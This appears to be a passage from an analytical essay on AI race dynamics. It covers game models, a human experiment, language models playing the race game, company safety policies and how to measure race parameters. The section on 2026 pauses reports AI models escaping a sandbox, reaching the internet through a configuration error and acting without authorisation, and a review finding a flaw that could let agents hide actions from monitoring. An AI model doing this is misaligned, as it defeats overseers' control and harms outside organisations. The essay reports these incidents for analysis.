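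| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

In this small game, it is an equilibrium for both players to be safe if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be at least 0.515. It is an equilibrium for both to be unsafe if *p* is at most 0.921. When *p* is 10 percent, both players should therefore be unsafe. When it is 60 or 90 percent, both outcomes are equilibria, and the game is a trust dilemma.

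The safe equilibrium disappears once players can be safe in some rounds and unsafe in others. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is unsafe once against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player's expected payoff rises from 59 to 99. As in the model by Roussel and colleagues, an agreement that is stable when players have only two extreme choices can fail when they can cheat a little.

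Domingos and Han also simulated a population that chooses among four strategies, including two that copy the rival's last move. The next table compares the simulation's results at its standard settings with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, simulation | Unsafe choices, people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The simulation predicts that unsafe play collapses between 60 and 90 percent, but in the comparison Domingos and Han had registered in advance, people behaved practically the same at both levels. The simulation matches people better if its players copy successful strategies much less reliably. At the settings that fit best, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time.

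People did choose the unsafe option more often when the risk was 10 percent than when it was higher. However, the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the group that faced a 60 percent risk. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

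### How strong the effect of falling behind is

After the registered hypotheses failed, an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions produced the finding in the paper's title. In the fullest regression, a player who is one step behind after a round in which both played safe has 34 percent higher odds of choosing unsafe. This would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to 57 percent. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out how the player began the race (p = 0.113).

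The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. These figures follow from the published coefficients.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

After a player's own unsafe choice, being behind is associated with less unsafe play. Since people chose unsafe more than half the time, this reversed pattern probably applies to most of the decisions. Even if the last three figures are indistinguishable from zero, they don't support a general rule that players who are behind take more risks.

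The response to a rival's behaviour is larger. In the same regression, a player who has just played safe and would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe has a 65 percent chance if the rival has just chosen unsafe. But two people who both like taking risks can look as if they are copying each other. The regression that Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the chance rises from 50 to only 57 percent, and the association narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

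The 2013 model and Stafford and colleagues' account of the gambling laggard both predict that a team will be less careful when it is behind. In earlier tournament experiments that Domingos and Han cite, people also took more risks when they were unlikely to win. Domingos and Han's own data are consistent with this prediction only after a round in which both players acted safely, and even then the evidence is weak.

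### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included Han and Domingos reported on language models that played the same game. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, compares seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the people in the earlier experiment. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

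| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but that average doesn't show how differently people played. The researchers used a program to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. GPT-5-nano used three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of its races, and Claude Opus 5 used only two patterns. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races matched none of the eleven.

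The effect of risk also differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash chose the unsafe option every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12 and 15 percent of the time at all three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, a sharper change than in people's choices.

The instructions affected play more than the rules did. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when one sentence described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. People's own willingness to take risks, measured before the race by their choice of gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

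The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, updated the state of the race 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. A model that makes such errors may choose between safe and unsafe for reasons unrelated to its incentives, so its choices are poor evidence about companies that hire people to study those incentives.

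Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

The study does not isolate the effect of the number of companies, as the researchers acknowledge, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The companies share a fixed income of 4 points per round, and each safe company gives up 1 point. If all are safe, each company earns 1 point per round in a group of two, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five. Five companies would lose points by all being safe even if they were not rivals. The study also had no matching two-company race to compare with the larger ones.

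If the prompt contained no sentence about the company's executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. Under instructions that favoured risk, it made them 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies in the lead tend to be those that were already taking risks. The human data have the same problem, because a player's position partly depends on their past choices.

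### What neither experiment tests

Neither experiment varied enmity. In a nine-round race in which both players are always unsafe, a winner who avoids a setback ends with about 118 points, a loser with about 18, and a winner who suffers a setback with none. Enmity is the 100-point gap between winning and losing divided by the 118-point gap between winning and a setback, which is about 0.85 in every group. Splitting the prize 75 to 25 between winner and loser would have lowered enmity to about 0.54 and let the researchers test whether people became more careful.

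The game also has no hazard externality, because a winner's setback does not affect the rival. A player can even do better by losing on purpose. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing an always-unsafe rival can play safe once, stay half a step behind, and keep 16.6 points from a nine-round race without any risk. Matching the rival in every round gives an expected 6.8 points. In the 2013 model, a team that dropped back would still suffer from any disaster the winner caused.

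Players could choose between only two levels of safety in each round, although they could reach intermediate levels over a whole race by mixing the two. All players started in equal positions and had full information, so the experiments also did not examine the effects of secrecy or a wide range of capabilities. They show that people respond only loosely to the incentives in a race, but they did not test the four claims about teams, enmity, prizes and information.

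### Company policies and the size of a lead

AI companies face the stakes that the experiments leave out. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so a company should be willing to stop for safety only as far as its lead allows.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents list dangerous capabilities and the steps a company promises to take if its models acquire them. At the highest danger level, OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until safeguards meet a set standard, and Meta's calls for stopping development. As the report summarizes them, these steps depend on what a model can do, not on how far ahead its developer is.

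Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is closer to the formula because it ties pausing to having a significant lead. One could read "significant" as at least *e*, the lead at which the top team in the 2013 model chooses full safety.

But a company could adopt such a policy without minding much whether it wins. A careful developer may believe that if it pauses without a lead, a less careful one will build the same system first. The 2013 model with private information includes this motive, since even teams with almost no enmity cut safety to keep less careful rivals from winning. A company might also remove an unconditional promise because customers, investors or regulators could hold it to account for breaking it. So although the policy fits the formula, we can't infer from it whether *e* is high or low.

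A written policy is also weak evidence of what a company does. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They add that outside checks on compliance are rare, partly because there are no standard audits and companies publish little. But they also report that several developers took a costly precaution in 2025. These developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold, and they added safeguards before they knew whether this had happened.

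The race looks close. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the leader on its index of AI capabilities changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, about once every seven weeks. If the lead Δ is as small as this suggests, the formula predicts little safety.

However, an index of finished models measures what companies achieve after taking precautions, which corresponds to the score, while Δ is the gap they would have without any precautions. In the safest equilibrium of the 2013 model, a leader below full safety uses its whole advantage to be safer than the second team, so their scores are equal. One would therefore expect the lead to keep changing hands whether the companies are equally capable or a strong leader tests for longer. Release schedules alone could also produce this pattern, if companies take turns releasing models and each new model beats the older ones.

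### Pauses in a close race

Several decisions in 2026 seem to contradict the formula. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment). In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI later shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

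A company that expects to lose its lead at any moment should not pause alone, but the 2013 model doesn't include time, so it can't distinguish a short pause from a permanent slowdown. The incident behind OpenAI's second pause happened in September and training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted less than a month. In Gan's baseline, each month of delay lowers a lab's odds against a rival by about 7 percent, so a month's pause would reduce its chance of beating two level rivals from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. A lab that cared only about winning would gain from the pause if it raised the chance of a safe victory, given that the lab won, from 90 to 95 percent. A pause this short is therefore compatible with intense competition.

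The pauses may also have little to do with a shared disaster. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them that suffered harm could sue OpenAI or stop buying from it, and OpenAI would bear the cost, not its rivals. In Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents, competition can make firms more careful for this reason. Such costs would explain why a company reacts strongly when its AI model breaks into other people's systems, but they would not make it careful about a disaster after which no one could sue.

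Regulation is another possible explanation. A company that pauses voluntarily may avoid stricter rules or help write them, which is more valuable when governments are already paying attention. The companies may also have paused because their executives believed that rivals were ready to slow down too, as in the theories of sustained pacing. OpenAI also used its pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws the agents found. Better containment is useful to a company even if it intends to race as fast as before.

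These explanations predict different patterns of pauses. If liability and reputation matter most, companies should pause after incidents that harm outsiders, whether they are ahead or behind. If the lead matters most, they should pause mainly when ahead. If companies are responding to one another, a pause by one should make the others more likely to slow down. Telling these explanations apart would require many pauses and a reliable measure of who was ahead each time, but so far there have been only a few pauses, most of them after incidents.

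Outsiders also can't tell how much a pause improved safety. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety evaluators, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

### Measuring *n*, *e*, μ and Δ

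Properly testing a race model against companies would require measuring the quantities in its formulas from data, which none of the papers presenting these models does.

The number of teams, *n*, depends on which competitors are counted. The 12 companies with safety frameworks include chip and cloud suppliers that may never compete for first place, but no Chinese company. A model of the rivalry between the United States and China would have two teams. With no information, enmity 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams, 60 percent with five and 83 percent with 12. In this case *n* matters only through a team's chance of winning, so asking a company's leaders how likely they think they are to finish first may be better than counting its competitors.

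Researchers could estimate enmity by asking executives and officials how much risk of disaster they would accept to win rather than let a rival win. But respondents have reasons to misstate it, since a reputation for hostility may discourage rivals and a reputation for caution may please regulators. Market values give another estimate. If investors thought a company would be worth $3 trillion after winning, $1 trillion after losing and nothing after a disaster, its *e* would be 2/3. That figure reflects shareholders' potential losses. A chief executive who also counts the lives at risk in a disaster would have a lower *e*, and one who wants a place in history might have a higher one.

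The capability range, μ, is measured in units of the delay that full safety would cause. Suppose the fastest and slowest of five developers would reach some level of AI 16 months apart if none of them took precautions. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random, five teams cover two thirds of the full range on average, so the range would be about 24 months. If full safety takes a year, μ is 2, and the predicted risk of disaster for two teams with enmity 1 and no information is zero. If it takes four years, μ is 0.5, and the predicted risk for the same two teams is 75 percent.

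Nobody knows how long it takes to reach full safety, because nobody has seen a developer do it. Bengio and colleagues find a lack of evidence on how severe and common the emerging risks are and how much precautions reduce them in practice. Companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, so readers can't tell from them what level of safety a company is aiming for.

Estimating the lead, Δ, requires adding back the time each company spent on precautions. Suppose one company releases a model after four months of safety testing, and its rival releases an equal model a month later after one month of testing. The visible lead is one month, but without testing it would have been four. If full safety takes a year, Δ is 4/12, or 0.33. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers have little access to information about how developers test their models. The pilot review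 at OpenAI shows that outsiders can sometimes get such access, although the reviewers were looking for security flaws, not measuring a lead.

Knowing the safety level that companies choose would not be enough to work out the conditions of the race, because different conditions can produce the same level. If each team's safety level were 0.5, the formula μ/(*en*) would fit two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, five teams with *e* = 0.8 and μ = 2, or 12 teams with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 3. A safety level is also hard to observe, because it is the probability of an event that has not happened. If developers won ten separate races, each with a 10 percent risk of disaster, there would still be a 35 percent chance of no disaster.

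Changes in safety may be easier to measure than its level. If capabilities and enmity stay the same and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, adding a sixth team should lower each team's safety by a sixth. Researchers could look for a fall in testing time or safety staff after a serious competitor enters. They would need the companies' internal records and would have to separate the entrant's effect from that of other changes in the same months.
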